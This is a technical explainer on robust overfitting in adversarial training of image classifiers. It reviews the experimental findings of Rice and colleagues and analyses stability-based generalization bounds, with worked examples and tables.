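# Why adversarially robust generalization fails: theories from stability, network size and linear models

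## What is robust overfitting, and what must a theory of it explain?

Robust overfitting is a failure of neural networks trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Partway through this training, the network's robustness on new data peaks and then declines, while its robustness on the training data keeps improving. A similar decline is rare when the same kinds of network are trained in the ordinary way.

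### Training against the worst perturbation

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, gives each possible label a score, and predicts the label with the highest score. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has $n = 50{,}000$ labelled training photographs, each with $d = 3{,}072$ colour values. Standard training adjusts the classifier's $P$ parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ small. The loss grows as the classifier gives the true label $y$ less probability.

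A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to $x$. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of $\delta$ in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. For CIFAR-10 images with colour values from 0 to 1, the usual setting is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$, so each value can change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. People barely notice such changes, but they can ruin the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images.

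Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard remedy its present form. Their method, adversarial training, solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the adversarial loss at $x_i$, the network's highest loss at any point within the radius. Mądry and colleagues stated their goal as an average over the whole population of examples, but a training run can average over only its $n$ examples. A network can do well on one average and badly on the other.

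Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks as $\delta$ varies. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a high one. It starts at a random point inside the allowed region and computes how the loss changes with each input coordinate. In the $\ell_\infty$ case it then moves every coordinate by a fixed step $s$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any coordinate that has strayed past $\varepsilon$:

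$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)$$

A common choice is ten steps of size $s = 2/255$, enough to cross the region from one side to the other. The training algorithm then updates $\theta$ as if $x + \delta$ were an ordinary input, and runs a new search the next time it uses the example.

PGD finds a harmful perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based searches miss little, but a longer search still lowered accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of test images correctly against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore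 an upper estimate that depends on the attack.

### What the error measures count

Clean error is the share of examples that the network misclassifies as they stand. Robust error is the share that at least one allowed perturbation makes it misclassify. Since $\delta = 0$ is always allowed, robust error can never be lower than clean error. Both measures have a training version, computed on the $n$ training examples, and a version for new data, which experimenters estimate on a held-out test set. The robust generalization gap is the difference:

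$$\text{gap} = \text{robust error on new data} - \text{robust error on the training data}$$

A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly or, in the looser sense common in classification, labels them all correctly. Under attack, it must also give the correct label at every point within $\varepsilon$ of each training input. Networks can often do this because they are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the data. In linear models, which have one weight per input coordinate, the overparameterization ratio $\gamma = d/n$ is the number of weights divided by the number of training examples.

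The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was known before robust overfitting was described. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the whole training set under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training set, although its clean accuracy was about 87%. The same procedure gave around 90% robust accuracy and a fairly small gap on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits. So the size of the gap depends on the data as well as the min-max objective.

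### The observation of 2020

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, looked at the whole course of training instead of its end point. Their best-known run repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ and a ten-step PGD attack. They trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier 28 layers deep and ten times the basic width, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The learning rate, the step size $\alpha$ of the parameter updates, started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

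Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate drop. It then rose to 51.4% over about 100 more epochs, while the adversarial loss on the training data kept falling.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three more image collections: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet (large photographs). Most of these runs used smaller residual networks. "Best" below is the lowest robust test error at any point in training, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

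| Data set | Norm | $\varepsilon$ | Best (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
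| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | see below | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows look the most dramatic but are probably the least reliable. They come from resuming the training of released models, one of which has an unknown training history, and the final $\ell_\infty$ figure has a standard deviation of almost 9 points. The paper also gives three different radii for the $\ell_2$ run (76/255, 128/255 and 3). The CIFAR-10 result is better supported. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, at the same radius, and its robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%.

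Picking the best epoch on the test set explains almost none of the peak. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop. The PreActResNet-18 chosen this way had 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest robust test error.

The learning-rate schedule is a more plausible cause, since robust test error on CIFAR-10 is lowest right after a drop in the rate. Gradual, linear, cosine and cyclic schedules all gave smoother error curves, but the error still rose eventually, and none reached as low a minimum. On SVHN, where the rate started lower, the rise began before any drop. One 50-epoch cyclic run, with a one-step attack that needs less computation, finished at about its best error. Overfitting returned in a longer run, so the short one seems to have avoided it by stopping early.

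Training with the one-step attack has a separate failure mode, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only that weak attack. A stronger attack fools the network even on its training images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, appears under the same attack used in training, and only on new data.

The finding also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. Plain adversarial training reaches 43.2% robust error on CIFAR-10 if it is stopped at the right moment, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a training method that balances clean against robust error. The TRADES result had seemed a clear advance over plain adversarial training. TRADES also overfits, and in Rice and colleagues' run its robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6%.

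In standard training, by contrast, test loss usually keeps improving along with training loss, and the best saved network tends to be one of the last, so practitioners train for as long as they can. Clean and robust error can move in opposite directions even within a single adversarial run. On CIFAR-10, clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% while robust error rose by 8.2 points. The same happened on SVHN, but on ImageNet clean error rose from 37.0% to 50.5% in the $\ell_\infty$ run.

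Rice and colleagues varied the width of their network and found that robust overfitting occurred at every width. Yet doubling the width from ten to twenty lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Longer training and a larger network both give a model more room to fit its data, but here only the longer training increased robust error. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes robust overfitting to surplus parameters as such.

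### The gap and the fall

Papers often use "robust overfitting" to mean either a large robust generalization gap at the end of training or a fall in robust accuracy on new data after it peaks. In the abstract of *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) apply the term to networks that fit perturbed training data and do poorly on test data, but in the introduction they apply it to the decline after a certain epoch. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) use it for the gap. *Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes the two and reserves the term for the decline. This usage is better because the decline is what Rice and colleagues named.

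Simple arithmetic connects them. At any epoch $t$,

$$\text{robust test error}(t) = \text{robust training error}(t) + \text{gap}(t).$$

Test error therefore rises only when the gap widens faster than training error shrinks. Suppose that over some stretch of training, robust training error falls from 50% to 5% and robust test error falls from 55% to 45%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 40, but the network has still become more robust on new data.

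In practice, a large gap between robust training and test accuracy can occur with almost no fall in robust test accuracy. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied a variant of adversarial training in which a network learns to match the probabilities predicted by an already robust "teacher" network. They ran five versions of the method on CIFAR-10 with each of two teachers. With a teacher whose predictions had low confidence on the hardest training images, the final gap averaged 28.1 points and robust test accuracy ended only 0.5 points below its peak. With a teacher whose predictions had high confidence on those images, the gap averaged 53.2 points and the fall 7.2. The gap and the fall were both larger with the second teacher, but the first teacher's results show that explaining the gap is not enough to explain the fall.

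This matters for judging theories because many address only the gap. Li and Li, for example, define a type of classifier with almost no clean error on new data, almost no robust error on its training data, and substantial robust error on new data. This definition describes a single finished classifier, so proving that a modest network can realize it shows that a large gap is possible, but not whether an earlier stage of training was any better. (Li and Li analyse the course of training separately.) Upper bounds on the gap that grow with training time, such as those from stability theory, come closer to explaining the fall in robustness, though an upper bound can rise while the actual error improves. To explain the fall, a theory has to follow the parameters through training and show why robustness on new data first improved and what later reversed the improvement.

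Lee and Chung also examined which images account for the fall in robust accuracy. In ordinary adversarial training of an 18-layer network, 10.2% of CIFAR-10 test images were robust at the peak but not at the end, while 3.3% became robust over the same period. The network still classified over 95% of the images that lost robustness correctly when they were unperturbed, so a general decline in its ability to classify images would not explain most of the fall.

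A full theory has six facts to fit:

1. At the end of training, robust error is much higher on new data than on the training data.
2. Robust accuracy on new data peaks during training and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training data still rises.
3. In standard training, the corresponding gap and fall are both mild.
4. Both grow with $\varepsilon$ over the usual range, although Wei and colleagues found a smaller fall at 12/255 and 16/255 than at 8/255.
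5. Clean accuracy on new data mostly survives while robust accuracy falls.
6. Both the gap and the fall shrink when the network has more data to train on.

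## Why does a worst-case loss make training less stable?

Stability theory bounds the generalization gap by how much a trained model depends on any single training example. If replacing one training photograph barely changes the model, the model's loss on that photograph should be close to its loss on a new one. For convex problems with a smooth loss, gradient descent has a strong stability guarantee. Adversarial training loses this guarantee because taking the maximum over perturbations makes the loss non-smooth.

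### Why stability limits the gap

Write $z = (x, y)$ for a labelled example and $h(\theta; z)$ for the adversarial loss there. Let $A(S)$ be the parameters that a training algorithm $A$ returns on a data set $S$ of $n$ examples. The algorithm is $\kappa$-uniformly stable if

$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[h(A(S); z) - h(A(S'); z)\big] \le \kappa$$

for every example $z$ and every two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which it draws examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002, and Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters on one randomly drawn example at a time.

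A stable algorithm has a small expected gap, and the proof takes a few lines. Draw $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$ independently from the same distribution. Let $S$ be the first sample, and let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'_i$. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ have the same distribution, exchanging them changes no average, so the expected training loss on example $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,h(A(S); z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,h(A(S^{(i)}); z'_i).$$

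The data set $S$ does not contain $z'_i$, so the expected loss on new data is $\mathbb{E}\,h(A(S); z'_i)$. Both expressions now measure the loss at the same point, $z'_i$, for two models whose training sets differ in one example. By the definition of stability they differ by at most $\kappa$. Averaging over $i$ gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss on new data} - \text{loss on the training data}]\,\big| \le \kappa.$$

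This bounds the gap in average adversarial loss. The robust generalization gap counts misclassified examples, so it needs a further argument.

### The step that needs a smooth loss

Hardt and colleagues found $\kappa$ for SGD by comparing two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same random draws, but one trains on $S$ and the other on $S'$. Each step moves the parameters by $-\alpha \nabla h(\theta; z)$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after $t$ steps. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the change in the parameters, then the two final models' losses on any example differ by at most $L\Delta_T$, so it is enough to bound $\Delta_T$.

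With probability $1/n$, a step uses the example on which the data sets differ. Each gradient has length at most $L$, so the step adds at most $2\alpha L$ to the distance.

With probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs use the same example. Their gradients $g$ and $g'$ can still differ, because the runs are at different points $\theta$ and $\theta'$. After the step, the squared distance is

$$\|\theta - \theta'\|^2 - 2\alpha\,\langle g - g', \theta - \theta'\rangle + \alpha^2\|g - g'\|^2.$$

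The last term increases the distance between the runs, and the proof needs smoothness to offset it. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the parameters. If the loss is also convex in $\theta$, the inner product in the middle term is at least $\|g - g'\|^2/\beta$. The middle term then cancels the last one whenever $\alpha \le 2/\beta$, so the distance cannot grow.

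Only the differing example adds distance, on average at most $2\alpha L/n$ per step. So

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T \le \frac{2L\alpha T}{n}, \qquad \text{expected gap} \le \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $T$ fixed, ten times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a step on a shared example can stretch the distance by a factor of $1 + \alpha\beta$. Hardt and colleagues therefore needed the step size to shrink like $c/t$ for some constant $c$. Their bound is of order $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$, with $q = \beta c$. The proof relies on SGD usually taking many steps before it first draws the differing example, and the steps are small by then.

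They also measured the distance directly by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on data sets that differed in one example. On image and text tasks, the distance grew more slowly than linearly in $T$ and tended to rise and fall with the generalization gap. So in standard training, the parameter distance seems to track generalization, even though the bounds on it are pessimistic.

### How the maximum creates kinks

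The adversarial loss $h$ keeps two of the three properties used above. If the loss at each fixed perturbation is convex and $L$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, so is the largest of these losses. But $h$ may not be smooth. Its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, so it jumps when a tiny change in $\theta$ makes a quite different perturbation the worst one.

The simplest case is a logistic model in one dimension. The input $x$ and the weight $w$ are single numbers, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-ywx})$. An attacker who can shift $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by lowering $ywx$ as far as possible, which is by $\varepsilon|w|$. The adversarial loss and its slope are therefore

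$$h(w) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-ywx + \varepsilon|w|}\big), \qquad h'(w) = \frac{-yx + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)}{1 + e^{\,ywx - \varepsilon|w|}} \quad (w \ne 0).$$

As $w$ approaches zero, the denominator approaches 2, so the slope tends to $(-yx - \varepsilon)/2$ from the left and $(-yx + \varepsilon)/2$ from the right. The slope therefore jumps by $\varepsilon$ at $w = 0$.

When $x = y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two slopes are $-0.55$ and $-0.45$. If one run is at $w = -0.0001$ and the other is at $w = 0.0001$, a step of size $\alpha = 0.1$ on this example moves the left run up by 0.055 and the right run up by 0.045. They end almost 0.01 apart, about fifty times as far as before. However close together the runs start on either side of the kink, one shared step leaves them about $\alpha\varepsilon$ apart. No finite $\beta$ can describe this loss, because the slopes differ by about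 $\varepsilon$ over an arbitrarily short distance.

In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) located the kinks in the loss for linear classifiers with many inputs. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the extra term is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which has a kink only at $w = 0$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which has a kink wherever any single weight crosses zero and the worst change to the matching input coordinate flips between $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. For general models, they showed that the loss is locally smooth if the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the allowed region, so the limit on perturbations is one cause of kinks.

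Rice and colleagues found larger falls under $\ell_\infty$ in three of their four image datasets, but this is only weak support because radii in the two norms are not comparable. A more recent paper, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, also points to such sudden flips, attributing robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function in the attack.

### What the kinks cost

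Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, redid the two-run argument for losses that are convex and Lipschitz but have kinks. On a shared example, convexity alone still makes the inner product $\langle g - g', \theta - \theta'\rangle$ non-negative, so the middle term cannot push the runs apart. Nothing now cancels the last term, which can be as large as $4\alpha^2L^2$. On shared examples, then,

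$$\Delta_{t+1}^2 \le \Delta_t^2 + 4\alpha^2L^2,$$

and $T$ such steps can produce a distance of $2L\alpha\sqrt{T}$. Adding the effect of the differing example gives their bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T \le 4L\Big(\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{\alpha T}{n}\Big).$$

The second term matches the smooth case up to a constant, but the first does not contain $n$. (A sharper version multiplies the first term by $T/n$ while $T < n$, so extra data helps only during the first pass.)

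Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over its 50,000 training images, one image per step, takes $T = 10^7$ steps. The old term, $T/n$, is then 200, and the new term, $\sqrt{T}$, is about 3,160, or about sixteen times as large. Doubling the data at fixed $T$ would halve $T/n$ but leave $\sqrt{T}$ unchanged. If the number of passes is fixed instead, $T$ grows with $n$, so $\sqrt{T}$ grows too. Both results fit poorly with the observation that more data narrows the robust generalization gap.

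The usual step size for a single pass over the data, proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, makes the bound larger than the whole range of the loss. Smaller steps can make the bound useful, but training then needs many more passes. Bassily and colleagues recovered the best possible rate with steps proportional to $n^{-3/2}$ and $T = n^2$, which for CIFAR-10 would mean 50,000 passes.

The $\sqrt{T}$ term is not just a product of a loose proof, since they also constructed a problem in which the runs really do separate this fast. The parameters start at zero, and every ordinary example has the loss

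$$\max\{0,\; w_1 - \nu,\; \dots,\; w_D - \nu\}$$

for a tiny threshold $\nu$. In one data set all the examples are ordinary. The loss is flat around the starting point, so that run never moves. In the other data set, a single example has a slightly sloping linear loss, and when SGD draws it, the step nudges all $D$ weights just above the threshold. All $D$ linear terms now tie for the maximum. The next ordinary step lowers one weight by $\alpha$, the step after it lowers another, and so on. These steps are at right angles to one another, so after $k$ of them the second run is about $\alpha\sqrt{k}$ from the first. One small nudge is enough to start the process.

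With $L$ and the radius of the parameter region both set to 1, the construction needs at least $\min\{T, 1/\alpha^2\}$ parameters. The one-dimensional logistic model has no new directions to move in, so its runs cannot keep separating in this way. The construction also depends on starting exactly at zero. Bassily and colleagues point out that a random start would break it, and practitioners start neural networks at random.

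### The diagnosis for adversarial training

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied both results to the adversarial loss. The upper bound applies directly, because the adversarial loss is convex and Lipschitz whenever the clean loss is. For the lower bound, they designed a smooth, convex clean loss in which the attacker breaks the tie by choosing which input coordinate to shift. For this loss and some $\varepsilon$, the two runs separate at the rate Bassily and colleagues found. The bound for smooth clean losses is only of order $L\alpha T/n$, so Xing and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is less stable than standard training.

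The lower bound proves that such a loss exists, but not that typical losses behave this way. The comparison with standard training also looks less direct than it first seems. In the construction, $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the step size, so the clean loss must curve very sharply for such a small shift to redirect its gradient. A loss that sharp appears to violate the condition $\alpha \le 2/\beta$, which the smooth bound requires.

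Xing and colleagues also looked at where kinks arise in practice. In linear regression with squared loss, one occurs where the model fits an example exactly. The attacker can then raise the error equally by pushing the prediction up or down, and the slightest change in the weights determines which direction is worse. A model that nearly fits all its training examples would be near many such kinks, so instability might be worst late in training, when robust overfitting appears, though this is a conjecture. Xing and colleagues proposed adding noise to the weights and inputs to keep training away from these points.

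For non-convex losses, their bound on the parameter distance is of order $(T/n)^{q/(q+1)}$, compared with $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$ for the smooth clean bound. Xing and colleagues connect this with the benefit of early stopping. The bound correctly favors stopping early, but on far too short a time scale. It is small only if training stops well within the first pass over the data, whereas robust test error in the best-known run of Rice and colleagues was lowest after about 100 passes. Xing and colleagues also say that a simple bound on parameter distance is not useful for neural networks, because the networks have so many parameters.

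Xiao and colleagues' more basic objection is that the bound does not contain $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, adversarial training turns into standard training and generalizes well, but at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ it generalizes badly. The bound is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

The logistic example shows where the proof loses the dependence on $\varepsilon$. With $x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the slope jumps by 0.1, but the proof uses only the fact that each gradient has length at most $L = 1.1$, so two gradients could differ by as much as 2.2. A proof that uses the size of the jump can give a bound that depends on $\varepsilon$.

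Standard training can also involve a non-smooth loss, because many networks use the activation function ReLU, $\max(0, u)$, which has a kink at zero. If kinks alone made training unstable, standard training of ReLU networks should be unstable too. Xiao and colleagues reply that, according to other work, the loss of heavily overparameterized networks is "semi-smooth", which helps to justify treating the clean loss as smooth.

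### Restoring smoothness by assumption

*Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) avoids the kinks by making an assumption about the inner maximum. It studies min-max training in general, including GDmax, which solves the inner problem completely before each parameter step. Adversarial training with a perfect attack works this way.

Their assumption is that the loss is $\mu$-strongly concave in the perturbation, so that it curves downward at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. Such a function has a single peak. When $\theta$ changes, the peak moves by at most $\beta/\mu$ times as much, where $\beta$ now bounds how fast the gradient changes with both the parameters and the perturbation. The worst perturbation therefore never jumps, the adversarial loss is smooth, and the recursion of Hardt and colleagues works again. For non-convex losses and steps of size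 $c/t$, the bound on the gap is once more of order $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$, now with

$$q = \beta c\Big(1 + \frac{\beta}{2\mu}\Big).$$

The bound grows faster with $T$ when the peak is flatter (smaller $\mu$). But it still shrinks like $1/n$, as in standard training, so it does little to explain the poor generalization that experimenters observe.

Deep networks do not satisfy the strong concavity assumption, because it allows only one peak and a network's loss around an image has many. A ReLU network is also linear in its input within each of many small regions, and the usual classification loss is convex in the network's scores. Within each region, the loss is therefore linear or curves upward as the perturbation varies, whereas strong concavity requires it to curve downward. The logistic model's loss is also convex in $\delta$, so the worst perturbation is always $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$,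 and it switches between them when $w$ changes sign.

Farnia and Ozdaglar acknowledge that the maximum is generally not smooth without strong concavity, and that their method gives no bound for GDmax in that case. Their deep-network experiments were on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The generalization gap was larger with 100 maximization steps per minimization step than with one. This result probably does not carry over to adversarial training, which searches for a separate perturbation for each example. Xing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for adversarial training, finding that an inaccurate attack adds a term to their stability bound.

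## How do perturbation size and training time enter the stability bound?

Xing and colleagues allow every kink in the adversarial loss to be as sharp as the Lipschitz constant permits, so their bound does not depend on the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues limit the sharpness of the kinks to an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, so their bound on the generalization gap grows with both $\varepsilon$ and the length of training.

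### How sharp a kink can be

Here $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the ordinary loss and, as before, $h(\theta; z)$ is the adversarial loss. Xiao and colleagues assume that $\ell$ is $L$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$, and that its gradient with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the input. $L_z$ therefore limits how much a small change to an image can alter a training step.

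Take two parameter vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the worst inputs for each. Since the gradient of $h$ is that of $\ell$ at the worst input, changing the parameters first and the input second gives

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1) - \nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + L_z\|z_1 - z_2\|.$$

Both worst inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Hence

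$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1) - \nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + \eta, \qquad \eta = 2L_z\varepsilon.$$

This property is approximate smoothness. With $\eta = 0$ it is ordinary smoothness, and a large enough $\eta$ admits any Lipschitz loss.

We can check the formula on the one-dimensional logistic model. Its parameter gradient is $-yx/(1 + e^{ywx})$, which changes with $x$ at a rate of $1/2$ when $w$ is near zero. The worst inputs on the two sides of $w = 0$ are $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the gradient jumps by $\tfrac12 \cdot 2\varepsilon = \varepsilon$, which matches the direct calculation. But $L_z$ must bound this rate for all weights and inputs, and the rate reaches about 1.1 for badly misclassified points. The formula therefore gives $\eta \approx 2.2\varepsilon$, about twice the jump at $w = 0$, which is the only one in this model.

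For images, the slack could be much larger. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\varepsilon$ has a Euclidean length of about $55\varepsilon$. The definition of $L_z$ uses the same norm as the perturbation, so $L_z$ can include a large factor due solely to the input dimension.

### From one step to a whole run

The rest of the proof follows the two-run argument of Hardt and colleagues. Suppose $h$ is convex in $\theta$, $\alpha \le 1/\beta$, and the two runs are a distance $\Delta$ apart when they train on a shared example. If their gradients differ by at most $\eta$, the step adds at most $\alpha\eta$ to the distance.

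If the gradients differ by more, let $e$ be the excess over $\eta$, which is at most $\beta\Delta$. Convexity and approximate smoothness together make the inner product $\langle g - g', \theta - \theta'\rangle$ at least $e^2/\beta$. The squared distance after the step is therefore at most

$$\Delta^2 - \frac{2\alpha e^2}{\beta} + \alpha^2(e + \eta)^2 \;\le\; \Delta^2 + 2\alpha\eta\Delta + \alpha^2\eta^2 \;=\; (\Delta + \alpha\eta)^2.$$

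So a shared example adds at most $\alpha\eta$ in either case. The replaced example adds at most $2\alpha L/n$ on average, as in the smooth case. The recursion is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_{t+1} \le \mathbb{E}\,\Delta_t + \alpha_t\Big(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\Big),$$

and summing over the run gives the main theorem for convex losses:

$$\text{expected gap} \le L\Big(\eta + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

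The bound depends on training time through the sum of the step sizes. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers the bound for standard training. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the $\eta$ term quickly becomes the larger one. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this happens once $\eta$ exceeds $L/25{,}000$.

For a strongly convex loss, which has curvature of at least some $m > 0$ in every direction, each shared step also pulls the runs together. The bound becomes $L\eta/m + 2L^2/(mn)$, which no longer grows with training time. There could still be a robust generalization gap, but the theory would give no reason for it to widen with longer training.

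For non-convex losses, a shared example multiplies the distance by up to $1 + \alpha\beta$ and then adds $\alpha\eta$. With step sizes of at most $c/t$ and losses between 0 and $B$, the result is

$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{B}{n-1} + \frac{(2L^2 + L\eta n)\,T^{q}}{\beta(n-1)}, \qquad q = \beta c.$$

When $n$ is large, the part of the bound due to kinks is about $L\eta T^q/\beta$. Xiao and colleagues state the theorem for $q = 1$, where this part grows linearly with $T$.

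In the convex case, linear growth cannot be the true rate for long, because the bound of Bassily and colleagues has an extra term of $4L\alpha\sqrt{T}$ and holds for every convex Lipschitz loss, even if it is not smooth. The new term, $\eta\alpha T$, is smaller only while $T < 16L^2/\eta^2$, and after that the older bound is tighter. With $L = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the crossover comes at 160,000 steps, which is about three passes over CIFAR-10 at one image per step, or about 400 passes in batches of 128.

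### The lower bound on parameter distance

Xiao and colleagues also show that the kinks can do real harm to stability. For some convex, approximately smooth loss and some pair of data sets that differ in one example,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_T \ge \text{constant}\times\Big(\eta\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{L\alpha T}{n}\Big).$$

The first term comes from a construction by Bassily and colleagues in which a single example moves a training run off a flat region of the loss. The version used here multiplies the loss on the ordinary examples by $\eta$. The proof requires at least as many parameters as training steps, and each update uses the whole data set instead of one random example.

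Xiao and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$ and $\varepsilon T$, which is more than the theorems prove. The lower bound concerns the distance between parameters, and in the construction that distance has little effect on the loss. The parameters in the nudged run move only to remove a tiny loss on the ordinary examples, so if the nudge is small enough, both runs end with almost no loss on those examples. The loss in the construction also belongs to the wider class of approximately smooth losses but is not itself an adversarial loss.

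### When the bound favours stopping

To turn the bound into advice about training time, Xiao and colleagues add an optimization error, which is how far the training loss remains above its minimum. The sum limits the excess risk, meaning the expected adversarial loss on new data minus the lowest value that any parameters could reach. For a convex loss and a constant step size, a standard result limits the optimization error at some step up to $T$ by $D^2/(\alpha T) + L^2\alpha$, where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Altogether,

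$$\text{excess risk} \le L\eta\alpha T + \frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n} + \frac{D^2}{\alpha T} + L^2\alpha.$$

The first two terms rise with $T$ and the third falls. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives the best stopping time and the value of the bound there:

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}, \qquad \text{excess risk} \le 2D\sqrt{L\eta + \frac{2L^2}{n}} + L^2\alpha.$$

Take $L = 1$, $D = 10$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 50{,}000$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the best stopping time is about 10,000 steps, and with $\eta = 0$ it is about 158,000. The bound on the excess risk changes over training as follows:

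| Steps | Bound with $\eta = 0.01$ | Bound with $\eta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 40,000 | 4.28 | 0.28 |
| 158,000 | 15.94 | 0.14 |

The bound has the right shape for robust overfitting. With kinks, it falls and then rises, while without them it keeps improving for much longer. Xiao and colleagues interpret robust overfitting as beginning when the $\eta$ term comes to dominate the others. The bound's values are much less convincing. Even at its lowest, the bound with kinks guarantees only that the excess risk is at most about 2, and a classifier that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a total loss of only 2.3.

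Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion about early stopping without assuming convexity. They studied two-layer networks with smooth activations and made no assumptions about the data distribution. If the network is wide enough, early stopping can limit how large their generalization bound gets.

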